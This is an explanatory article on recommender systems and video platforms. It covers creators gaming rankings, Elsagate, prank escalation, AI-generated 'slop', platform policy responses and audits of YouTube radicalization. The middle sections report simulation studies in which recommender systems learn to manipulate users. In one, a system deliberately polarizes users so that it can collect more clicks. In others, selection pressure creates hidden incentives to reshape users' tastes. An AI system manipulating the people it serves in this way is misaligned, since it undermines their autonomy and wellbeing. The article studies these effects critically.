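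Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore publish their ranking metric, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game it. Acting on this would be risky because the proof assumes that all viewers are alike. In some of the paper's other cases, where viewers vary, gaming is free and average quality is close to zero. The proof also covers only gaming that costs less than quality. If a unit of gaming cost more than 1 in the example, creators would give it up and average quality would return to 6.7, so a severe crackdown on gaming could work even though a mild one could be worse than none.

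One of the paper's theorems shows that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can't happen when viewers are alike, as the table illustrates. Viewers must differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate, and the proof also assumes two creators and free gaming. Suppose some viewers will accept three times as much gaming as others. A creator can win them with no quality and *g* = 3, but the less tolerant viewers will refuse that video. A video that both groups accept needs *q* = 1 and *g* = 2 to reach the same engagement. Creators therefore tend to pick one group. With many groups, each creator can expect to win only a small part of the audience, so they spend little on quality. Engagement falls too, because the less tolerant groups won't accept much gaming without quality. The theorem needs a large number of groups, although the paper's simulations suggest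 that two may be enough.

All these results assume that viewers know what a video will be worth to them before they watch it. Nobody in the game clicks on false match highlights, because viewers would see through them and the platform would already have ruled them out. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues suggest treating the viewer's refusal as a decision to leave the platform altogether. That is a much weaker check on creators, since one bad video rarely makes anyone leave. The game also gives the whole prize to a single winner and assumes that all creators face the same costs. With these assumptions, its numbers are not reliable forecasts for YouTube.

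### Elsagate

Young children are much less able than the viewer in the game to weigh up each video and decline the bad ones. In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to many YouTube videos that looked like children's cartoons but contained violence, injections or sexual themes. Many starred Spider-Man or Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, so people called the affair "Elsagate". The titles often strung together the names of popular characters and nursery rhymes, which helped the videos appear in searches and beside real cartoons. When a toddler recognises Elsa and watches one of these videos to the end, the system records a completed view, just as it does when a toddler enjoys *Frozen*.

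During 2017, YouTube withdrew advertising from videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, and in November it closed dozens of channels. The number of near-identical copies suggests that many creators made these videos because they drew views, though motives were not always clear and some of the videos may have started as parodies for adults. The problem has continued, and in March 2026 YouTube added an advertising rule against gory or disgusting videos of young-looking characters in distress, "whether human or non-human".

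### Pranks

The person harmed by a prank video is often someone other than the viewer. Moses (2026), in *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?*, drew on his time in YouTube's trust and safety team to describe what he calls "micro-escalation". Some pranksters take over a shop's intercom, which annoys the staff but does little harm. Viewers tire of seeing the same joke, so creators move on to more provocative pranks, such as fake thefts, fake kidnappings and confrontations with strangers who may respond violently.

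YouTube bans pranks that make people believe they are in imminent danger, but it allows exceptions for artistic value. Moses thinks these exceptions explain why many aggressive pranks stay up, especially when the video ends by revealing that it was a joke. He argues that they don't explain why YouTube recommends the pranks.

Moses gives no measurements showing that escalation attracts more views. He says that the mild pranks get tens of thousands of views within hours and the invasive ones about a hundred thousand in a day, but these figures cover different periods and different channels. His account does fit the game, in which creators succeed by offering slightly more than their rivals. But in the game, as in the model of the impulsive viewer, only the viewer's benefit counts. Viewers may enjoy the more dangerous prank more. If so, it isn't gaming, and even a platform that perfectly maximised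 their benefit would recommend it.

### Mass-produced AI video

In the creator game, each person makes one video and has to pay for it. AI video generators let one person make many videos and spend less on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one clip in a thousand takes off and earns 500 dollars, while the rest earn nothing. The average clip then earns 50 cents. Nobody could film and edit a clip for that, but someone who can generate one for 10 cents makes an average profit of 40 cents per clip and should make as many as possible. A speaker in a discussion published by Brookings (2026) described YouTubers who teach this method for children's videos: "make them at scale and something will trend". Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media compared the method to a lottery in a report from Michigan Public (2025).

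People call the result "AI slop", meaning mass-produced AI videos that are cheap to make, often bizarre, and designed to hold attention (Fortune, 2026). But Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines whose kitten clips featured in the Michigan Public report, makes one or two videos a day and says he finds making them creative and fun.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) analyses a market in which creators can either use an AI generator or work by hand. In equilibrium, some creators strictly prefer the generator and the rest are indifferent between the two. Unless the generator is perfectly trained, the mix of content is also distorted, and none of the payment schemes in the paper can fully correct this. Like the game above, the model is simplified, and in practice many people still film their own videos.

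The most widely quoted measurement of AI slop on YouTube comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, including AI ones. In October 2025, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. It classed 104 (21 percent) as AI-generated and 165 (33 percent) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive and nonsensical videos, which are often made with AI. The two groups overlap by an unknown amount, so the percentages can't be added.

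For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026 and found that 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 percent, were slop. Kapwing calls this nearly three times the YouTube figure, but the TikTok count came seven months later and also included low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and voiceovers. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular tags, where the share of slop was 57.4 percent in the children's category, 35 percent in science and education, and under 2 percent in music, fitness and fashion.

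The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos, mostly Shorts, that YouTube recommended to young children (republished in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, 2026). More than 40 percent of the videos in one 15-minute session, which began with a CoComelon song, appeared to contain AI-generated visuals.

These figures show that a new or young viewer can easily run into a lot of AI video. They don't show how much an average viewer sees, because each feed figure comes from one account or session, and a new account has no history to personalise from. They also don't separate the ranker's effect from the volume of uploads. If half of all new children's clips were AI-generated, a feed that picked from those clips at random would also be about half AI. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can say which explanation is right for YouTube.

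Kapwing examined 15,000 popular YouTube channels and found 278 that posted only slop, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*. Together, those channels had more than 63 billion views and might earn about $117 million a year. The largest, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year. These estimates are views multiplied by an average advertising rate, so actual incomes could be quite different. Many of the producers live in countries where the median wage is lower than what a successful channel can earn, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

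Syeda Jaria Hassan, a creator in Pakistan who used to teach at a Montessori school, told the New York Times that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job. When the reporters asked about distracting effects, she replied that children's television and other YouTube channels rely on them too. That is a fair point, and formats do spread this way, with creators adopting effects that others already use.

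### How the platforms have responded

YouTube has mainly responded by restricting which videos can earn money. In July 2025, it renamed its rule against "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covers mass-produced videos. The company called this a minor update because such videos had never been eligible for a share of advertising revenue. In July 2026, it divided the rule into three categories: generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, and AI personas that discuss sensitive topics. Tubefilter (2026) reported that this change also explained existing rules more clearly. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, staged animal rescues fall into the second category, and a channel can lose its revenue for them whether or not the creator used AI.

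These rules take away advertising revenue but leave the ranking formula unchanged. They should discourage people who depend on that revenue, but they won't stop those with another source of income, such as the South Korean channel in Kapwing's report that had 2.02 billion views and what appeared to be an affiliate link to an online shop. Enforcement has also depended partly on outsiders. When the New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company cut all five off from advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reported that more than 200 organisations and experts signed an open letter in April 2026, after the Times article appeared, asking YouTube and Google to act on AI videos for children.

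By June 2026, YouTube had also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify slop (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. Their complaint reflects why ranking by quality is difficult in the game. The platform can't see how much effort went into a video, so it has to judge by outward signs, which honest work can share with slop.

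The platforms encourage people to make videos with AI. Neal Mohan named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026 but also reported that more than a million channels had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026). These positions are compatible if the tools mostly help people make good videos, but YouTube has published nothing to show whether they do. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that TikTok's payment programme requires creators to have at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, which makes viral AI clips attractive to produce.

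Viewers have some control over how much AI content they see. TikTok lets them ask for less of it, and Pinterest has a filter for it. Oisin (2026) reported in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* that YouTube had no setting to block it as of November 2026, though people could limit their time on Shorts. Otherwise, viewers have to rely on the recommender to learn from what they do, and someone who shares an AI clip to make fun of it may well be shown more of them.

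## How recommendations change the data and the viewer

Viewers can click only on videos the platform shows them, so a recommender learns from responses to its own earlier choices. Platforms retrain their models regularly to keep up with new uploads and changing tastes, and each round of training uses data that the previous version helped produce. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (2021), Knott, Hannah and colleagues warn that a system trained this way can learn to give each person "more of the same".

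### Videos that never get a second chance

Suppose two new videos, X and Y, are equally good, and each has a true click-through rate of 10 percent. A simple ranker shows each ten times and from then on shows whichever has the higher click-through rate so far. By luck, X gets two clicks and Y gets none.

| | Impressions | Clicks | Measured click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X after the trial | 10 | 2 | 20% |
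| Y after the trial | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| X, 1,000 impressions later | 1,010 | 102 | 10.1% |
| Y, 1,000 impressions later | 10 | 0 | 0% |

X's measured rate falls towards its true value but never reaches zero, so the recommender never shows Y again. Anyone reading the log would think X was far more popular.

A video like Y has a 35 percent chance of getting no clicks from its first ten impressions. In 45 percent of these trials, one video gets at least one click and the other gets none, and the ranker permanently drops the unlucky one. Even a better video, with a true click rate of 15 percent, would get no clicks about one time in five.

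The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some impressions to videos whose appeal is still uncertain. If Y had received 50 of the later 1,000 impressions, it would have had about five clicks, and its measured rate would have risen to 8 percent. Knott and colleagues list several standard methods, but companies don't disclose how much they explore. Exploration gives some viewers a worse video than the platform could have offered. Real rankers also estimate a new video's appeal from its resemblance to older ones, so few videos depend entirely on their first ten impressions. But if that first estimate is too low, the video may not get the impressions that would correct it.

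Engineers can also correct for how often the old system showed each item. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item 18 percent of the time and the best item less than 2 percent. A new system trained on this log without correction weighted each item by its value multiplied by how often the old system had shown it, so it favoured the middling items, 5 and 6, and chose the best one less than 5 percent of the time. The correction weights each logged example by the new system's probability of showing that item divided by the old system's probability. Responses to rarely shown items then count for more, and with this change the new system found the best item. Rankers need a separate correction for a video's position in the list. Reweighting cannot help a video that the old system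 never showed, because the log has no responses to it.

### When viewing changes the viewer

In the example, the appeal of X and Y stays fixed, but real viewers' tastes change as they watch. Someone who watches a beginner's chess video may learn enough to enjoy a harder one, and someone who has seen twenty fake thefts may find a shop intercom prank dull. The recommender then trains on the new behaviour and adjusts the feed to match.

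*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with real users, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign intended to do social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour. After the campaign ended, the mix of content in their feeds remained changed and their engagement remained higher. The study treats this as a backfire because the campaign had made the platform more engaging, which nobody had designed the recommender to do.

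Whether training rewards a recommender for changing tastes depends on how far ahead it looks. A ranker that scores one impression at a time picks the video with the highest expected immediate reward, E[*r*<sub>0</sub>]. Reinforcement learning can instead train a system to maximise

E[*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …]

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, such as a click, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

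Suppose video P has a 10 percent chance of a click and doesn't change the viewer's tastes. Video Q has an 8 percent chance, but showing it makes the viewer more interested in its subject, so each of the next ten recommendations has a 12 percent chance of a click instead of 10. A one-impression ranker picks P. If later clicks count in full, P leads to 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.10 expected clicks and Q to 0.08 + 10 × 0.12 = 1.28, so the long-horizon system picks Q. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the two are almost equal, and below that P wins. The calculation is the same whether Q is an introduction to astronomy or the first part of a conspiracy series.

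The one-impression ranker can change viewers' tastes just as much if the video with the most clicks happens to change them. But its training doesn't reward that change, so it isn't trained to give up a click now to get more later.

Some recommenders do optimise for the longer term. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains on the discounted reward from a whole sequence of recommendations, and *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to bring users back. According to New Statesman, Google researcher Minmin Chen said in 2019 of a YouTube system called Reinforce that "we can really lead the users towards a different state". The aim was to broaden people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. But a recommender can use reinforcement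 learning without a long horizon. Kuaishou's P-Score, for example, rates each video by the predicted response to that video.

### Selection can lengthen the horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can start to pursue long-term effects even when its own training optimises only one step ahead. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that prediction gets easier. The incentive to change the audience is "hidden" if the training method gives the system no way to learn from it.

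They tested this with a small game in which a player's reward depends on its current move and its previous one.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next one. A learner that considers only the current reward should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so this selection spread cooperation, even though each learner still trained on its immediate reward. Large groups and frequent replacement made cooperation more likely to spread.

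Moving the learners between copies of the game at every step largely stopped the cooperation, because a learner's sacrifice then benefited whichever learner came next. Even without selection, though, a method called Q-learning, set to look only one step ahead, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperating now with rewards that came from having cooperated before.

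The same paper simulates a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of reader always increases that type's interest in the topic, and readers who dislike the top article use the service less. Selecting among 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Typically, a single type of reader made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and moving recommenders between environments didn't solve the problem in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so it shows how selection can amplify them but not how large they are in practice.

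A/B tests are also a form of selection. If a new ranker changes people's tastes during a two-week test and they watch more as a result, the extra viewing counts in its favour because those people are still in its test group. Engineers who launch the winner could therefore select for rankers that change tastes, even though every version scores one impression at a time. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, and two weeks may be too short for most tastes to change much.

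### Tampering with the user

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender designed to look ahead. They say a system exploits "user tampering" if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices didn't affect people's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The "strong left" user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. In the simulation, showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from research on polarisation and simplified it heavily. They trained a Q-learning system to get as many clicks as possible from 30 recommendations.

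For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their political leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this model, and the system showed them articles they liked from the start. The strategy also worked on users who were not included in training.

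Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user lowers expected clicks by 0.3, so a ranker that considered only the next impression would never show one. The manipulative strategy showed them anyway, but its rewards were similar to those of a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform could sometimes avoid manipulation while losing few clicks.

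### Putting a price on changed tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect and discourage such changes. Their model represents a viewer's tastes at time *t* as a vector *u*<sub>*t*</sub> and a chosen item as a vector *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, and defines engagement as their product, *x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub>. A system that completely rewrites someone's tastes can score very well on this measure, because it compares each item with the person's tastes at that time.

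Carroll and colleagues therefore also judged the same items by the viewer's initial tastes, *u*<sub>0</sub>, and by the tastes the viewer would have developed with random recommendations, *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>rnd</sup>. Their penalised system maximises the total of

*x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>rnd</sup>

The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated viewing histories.

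| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from items that viewers would not originally have valued. The one-step system also shifted tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues call the penalised system's engagement slightly lower, but it was 30 percent below the unpenalised system's. A company that counts a 0.1 percent increase in app time as a significant gain would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

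A real platform can't observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what people saw and chose. Its estimates put the penalised and unpenalised systems in the right order but overstated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

The simulated users adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and certain tastes make their choices more predictable. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation this way so that a system optimising for the long term would gain by moving users towards those tastes, and they warn that real settings may differ. Random recommendations are also a doubtful baseline for how tastes "naturally" develop, because a random feed reflects whatever people upload most.

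### Letting users switch

Competition might restrain a harmful recommender without anyone having to measure people's tastes. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, tested this idea in a toy model of a society, without videos. Linked agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. Agents tend to copy neighbours who score well. When an agent wants to drop a cheating neighbour, the recommender supplies a replacement.

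The paper is about user retention, but it measures engagement by how often agents ask for a new neighbour. Agents ask only when they have a neighbour who cheats, so a recommender can get more requests by supplying cheats. Systems trained to maximise requests left few cooperators in networks of 10, 100 and 500 agents, though about half the agents cooperated in the network of 30. More agents cooperated under systems trained to maximise cooperation.

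Carvalho then let 1,000 agents switch recommenders by copying more successful neighbours. For this test, he replaced the trained systems with two simple rules. The engagement rule, which represented the engagement maximiser, recommended random agents, and the cooperative rule recommended random cooperators. With only the engagement rule, 6 percent of agents ended up cooperating. When a tenth of the agents started with the cooperative rule, it spread to more than half of all agents, and 47 percent cooperated.

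The contest also produced almost six times as many requests as the engagement rule did alone, so the rule did not represent a system that maximises engagement well. The agents can see who is doing better and switch freely, whereas a YouTube viewer cannot easily tell whether people on another platform are better off. Carvalho suggests that a recommender trained under competition might treat users well until it dominated and then exploit them.

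### Is this already happening?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people so that "they become more predictable". He argued that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm pushes people towards extremes. In a forum post that quotes the passage, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that current ones did. zdgroff reasoned that changing people is hard and would probably gain little compared with showing them what they already like.

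A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system built to maximise immediate clicks will show it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, but the system would have shown them this content even if their views had never changed. Another commenter replied that if preferences can be changed and algorithms are good enough to detect this, there is strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell describes.

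The simpler explanation fits a one-impression ranker better, because its training doesn't reward making people more predictable later. Russell's mechanism needs either a longer horizon or selection of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. Making people more predictable also helps the platform only if they predictably click, not if they predictably ignore everything. The two explanations have different remedies. Shortening the horizon would remove the reward for changing people, but it would leave extreme videos at the top if they get the most clicks today.

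To test Russell's view, reallyeli proposed giving an algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click on and a less popular one that polarises those who do. Repeatedly choosing the second would be evidence for Russell's view, and the simulated system of Kasirzadeh and Evans gave up clicks in much the same way. So far, only simulations have shown a recommender learning to change people's tastes because doing so increases engagement.

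Some of the evidence that exposure changes tastes also comes from simulated viewers. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. This result may show only that language models reproduce a familiar pattern in human behaviour.

Experiments with real people have mostly tested whether recommendations change opinions at all, regardless of the system's incentives. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, call the evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes mixed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube and found that more partisan recommendations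 had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. But people watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing.

A longer experiment did find an effect, but on X, which consists mainly of posts rather than videos. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. The study detected no change in which party they supported. Nature Asia reported that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts, which could explain the shift without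 the algorithm having learned to change anyone's mind.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect. People who had used it were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts could keep appearing in a chronological feed. This may help explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those studies couldn't show whether the algorithm had already changed people before the experiments began.

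## What audits of harmful recommendations have found

YouTube doesn't give outsiders its logs or ranking formula, so researchers who want to know whether it recommends harmful videos have to work from what appears on the screen. They do this in five main ways.

| Method | What researchers see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the platform suggests to a program with a known viewing history | What a real person would have chosen from those suggestions |
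| Browsing panels | What volunteers watched, and in some studies what YouTube offered them | What the same people would have watched without recommendations |
| Bots that replay a real history, then only follow recommendations | How far a person's own choices differ from the recommended path | How earlier recommendations shaped those choices |
| Donated reports | Videos that volunteers regret watching | Harmful videos that viewers enjoyed |
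| Imitation platforms | How people react when researchers change the recommendations | The effect of months of viewing |

Most of these studies are about political extremism. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommender "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that it leads people from ordinary political videos to increasingly extreme ones, a path that critics call a rabbit hole. In a filter bubble, which is milder, the feed stays on the viewer's side of politics but doesn't become more extreme.

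In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules. It later reported that people were watching much less of this content. Findings about the 2018 recommender may therefore not apply to the 2020 version, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old one.

### Before the 2019 changes

Homa Hosseinmardi led the largest study of the earlier period, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), which used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. News made up 11 percent of what they watched on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream channels. The far-right audience was small and shrank slightly over the four years, although its total watch time grew a little. "Anti-woke" channels gained both viewers and watch time. People didn't drift towards more extreme videos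 within a session, and the team concluded that viewing of radical content depended more on people's preferences than on recommendations.

The records contain what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them. If the recommender had suggested a far-right video at every step and nearly everyone had ignored it, the data would look the same. An average can also hide a few people who did become more extreme.

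Another 2020 study, by Ribeiro and colleagues, followed nearly 6 million people who commented on YouTube videos. As Liu and colleagues recount, people who commented on milder "alt-lite" channels were more likely to comment later on white-nationalist "alt-right" ones. YouTube often recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder channels, but the researchers found no such recommendations from mainstream news. Recommendations that drew viewers towards more extreme videos would produce roughly this pattern, but so would people with a growing interest in the far right looking for more.

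*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, covers seven studies of extremism and reports that six of them implicated the recommender. One found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. The count of six out of seven does not settle the question, because it gives every study the same weight, and it is possible that hardly anyone takes the two-click path.

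### The small audience for extremist channels

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension. Between July and December 2020, the extension saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including the list of suggestions. Using lists compiled by experts, the researchers classed 290 channels as extremist and 322 as "alternative", meaning that they present discredited views as unfairly marginalised ones. The alternative group is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 22 percent of the time that participants spent watching alternative channels.

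Six percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15 percent watched anything from an alternative one. Viewing time was far more concentrated, with 0.6 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in this sample, so a few individuals could change the estimate a lot.

Most of the participants had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 survey. Hostile sexism, which the survey measured on a scale from 1 to 5, predicted later viewing of extremist channels. For an otherwise typical person, the model predicted about five seconds of viewing a week at the lowest score and 51 minutes at the highest. Racial resentment also predicted this viewing, but not when the model included hostile sexism. The videos that people watched in 2020 can't have caused the attitudes measured in 2018, but videos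 they watched before the survey might have.

The extension also showed that 41 percent of the suggestions on the pages of extremist-channel videos led to other extremist-channel videos. Such suggestions were very rare on the pages of ordinary videos. People who subscribed to the extremist channel they were watching, or to a similar one, accounted for 85 percent of views of extremist channels. About half the visits to these channels came from other websites, compared with 42 percent of visits to mainstream news videos, so that figure doesn't by itself show that people were seeking the channels out.

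Chen and colleagues then counted how often something like a rabbit hole occurred. Each row of this table adds a condition to the rows above it.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
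| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If 2 billion people each watched one YouTube video a day, even a rate of one visit in 10,000 would produce 200,000 of these steps daily. This figure only illustrates the scale, because the rate comes from Americans using desktop browsers in 2020. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The last two conditions exclude subscribers, some of whom may have found the channel through a recommendation. The people most open to such videos may also have become committed viewers before 2019.

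*Systematic review* seems to count an early report from this project among the six studies that implicate the recommender, although the final version concludes that YouTube wasn't sending people down rabbit holes in 2020. Both descriptions have some basis, because the recommender kept recommending extremist videos to people who already watched them but rarely recommended them to anyone else.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) also measured whether people's views changed, using a smaller panel. It used two surveys and people's YouTube viewing in the year between them to compare 52 people who had become more extreme with 286 whose views had not changed. Those who had become more extreme watched more videos about gaming, technology and vehicles, while the others watched more comedy, music and films. Because the first group was small and there was no record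 of what YouTube suggested to them, the study can't separate the effect of the videos from the kind of person who likes them.

### Test accounts that follow every suggestion

In December 2023, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues published the largest test with automated accounts, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They created 100,000 browser profiles and used each one to play 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each profile's homepage and followed the Up Next suggestion 20 times in a row.

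To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*) those people followed. The video's slant is then

slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

which runs from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right.

The test found clear filter bubbles. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 percent of the very right-wing profiles and very left-wing for 58 percent of the very left-wing ones. The test found hardly any sign of a rabbit hole. Over 20 steps, the average slant of the like-minded videos moved from +0.77 to +0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left. With so many profiles, these shifts are statistically significant, but a viewer would be unlikely to notice them.

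Haroon and colleagues also checked for channels on existing lists of "problematic" ones. These made up 1.2 percent of suggestions at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth. By the end, 36 percent of the profiles had received at least one. This figure is much larger because the chance of meeting at least one such channel grows with each step. With a 2.2 percent chance at each step, for example, it reaches 36 percent after 20 steps. A newspaper could accurately report either the small share or the large one, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

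The lists are also open to question. They include categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as QAnon and white-nationalist channels, and a video from a listed channel may be harmless. Still, none of the profiles had watched any of these channels in training, so YouTube introduced them without a direct request. This is some of the better evidence that the recommender does more than repeat a viewer's history.

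Real people don't behave like these profiles, which followed each recommendation regardless of what it was. The test shows which videos the recommendations lead to, but it doesn't measure how many people would follow them or how doing so would affect their opinions.

### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined a panel with test accounts. They chose 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, using desktop browsing data from October 2021 to December 2022. Of the 125, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right channels. The researchers deliberately oversampled far-right viewers, since only about 1 percent of viewing histories resembled theirs.

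For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating the person. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. If *y*<sup>user</sup> is the average partisanship of the videos on the real person's path and *y*<sup>rec</sup> is the average on a path made up only of recommendations, then

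preference = *y*<sup>user</sup> − *y*<sup>rec</sup>

A positive difference means the person's own choices were more partisan than what YouTube would have played. The difference was close to zero for centrists. For people who watched far-right channels, it was positive and grew with the amount they watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations, if anything, moderated what these people saw.

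The measurement is sound, but the conclusion that the recommender has a moderating influence needs some care. If YouTube always listed two far-right videos among 20 suggestions, a viewer who always clicked on one of them would watch only far-right videos, while a bot picking at random from the same list would get one 10 percent of the time. By this comparison the recommender would appear to have a moderating influence, even though every far-right video the viewer watched came from a recommendation. The bot that took the top suggestion better reflects what autoplay does, and it also ended up with less partisan videos than the real person.

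The person's own path doesn't show what they would watch without a recommender either, because it includes clicks on recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped their tastes.

A second experiment tested how long far-right recommendations persist after a user stops watching far-right videos. Bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news, and after about 30 videos the far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history. So a person who wants to stop seeing far-right videos can clear most of them from the sidebar fairly quickly, though an experiment with bots can't measure how many people want to.

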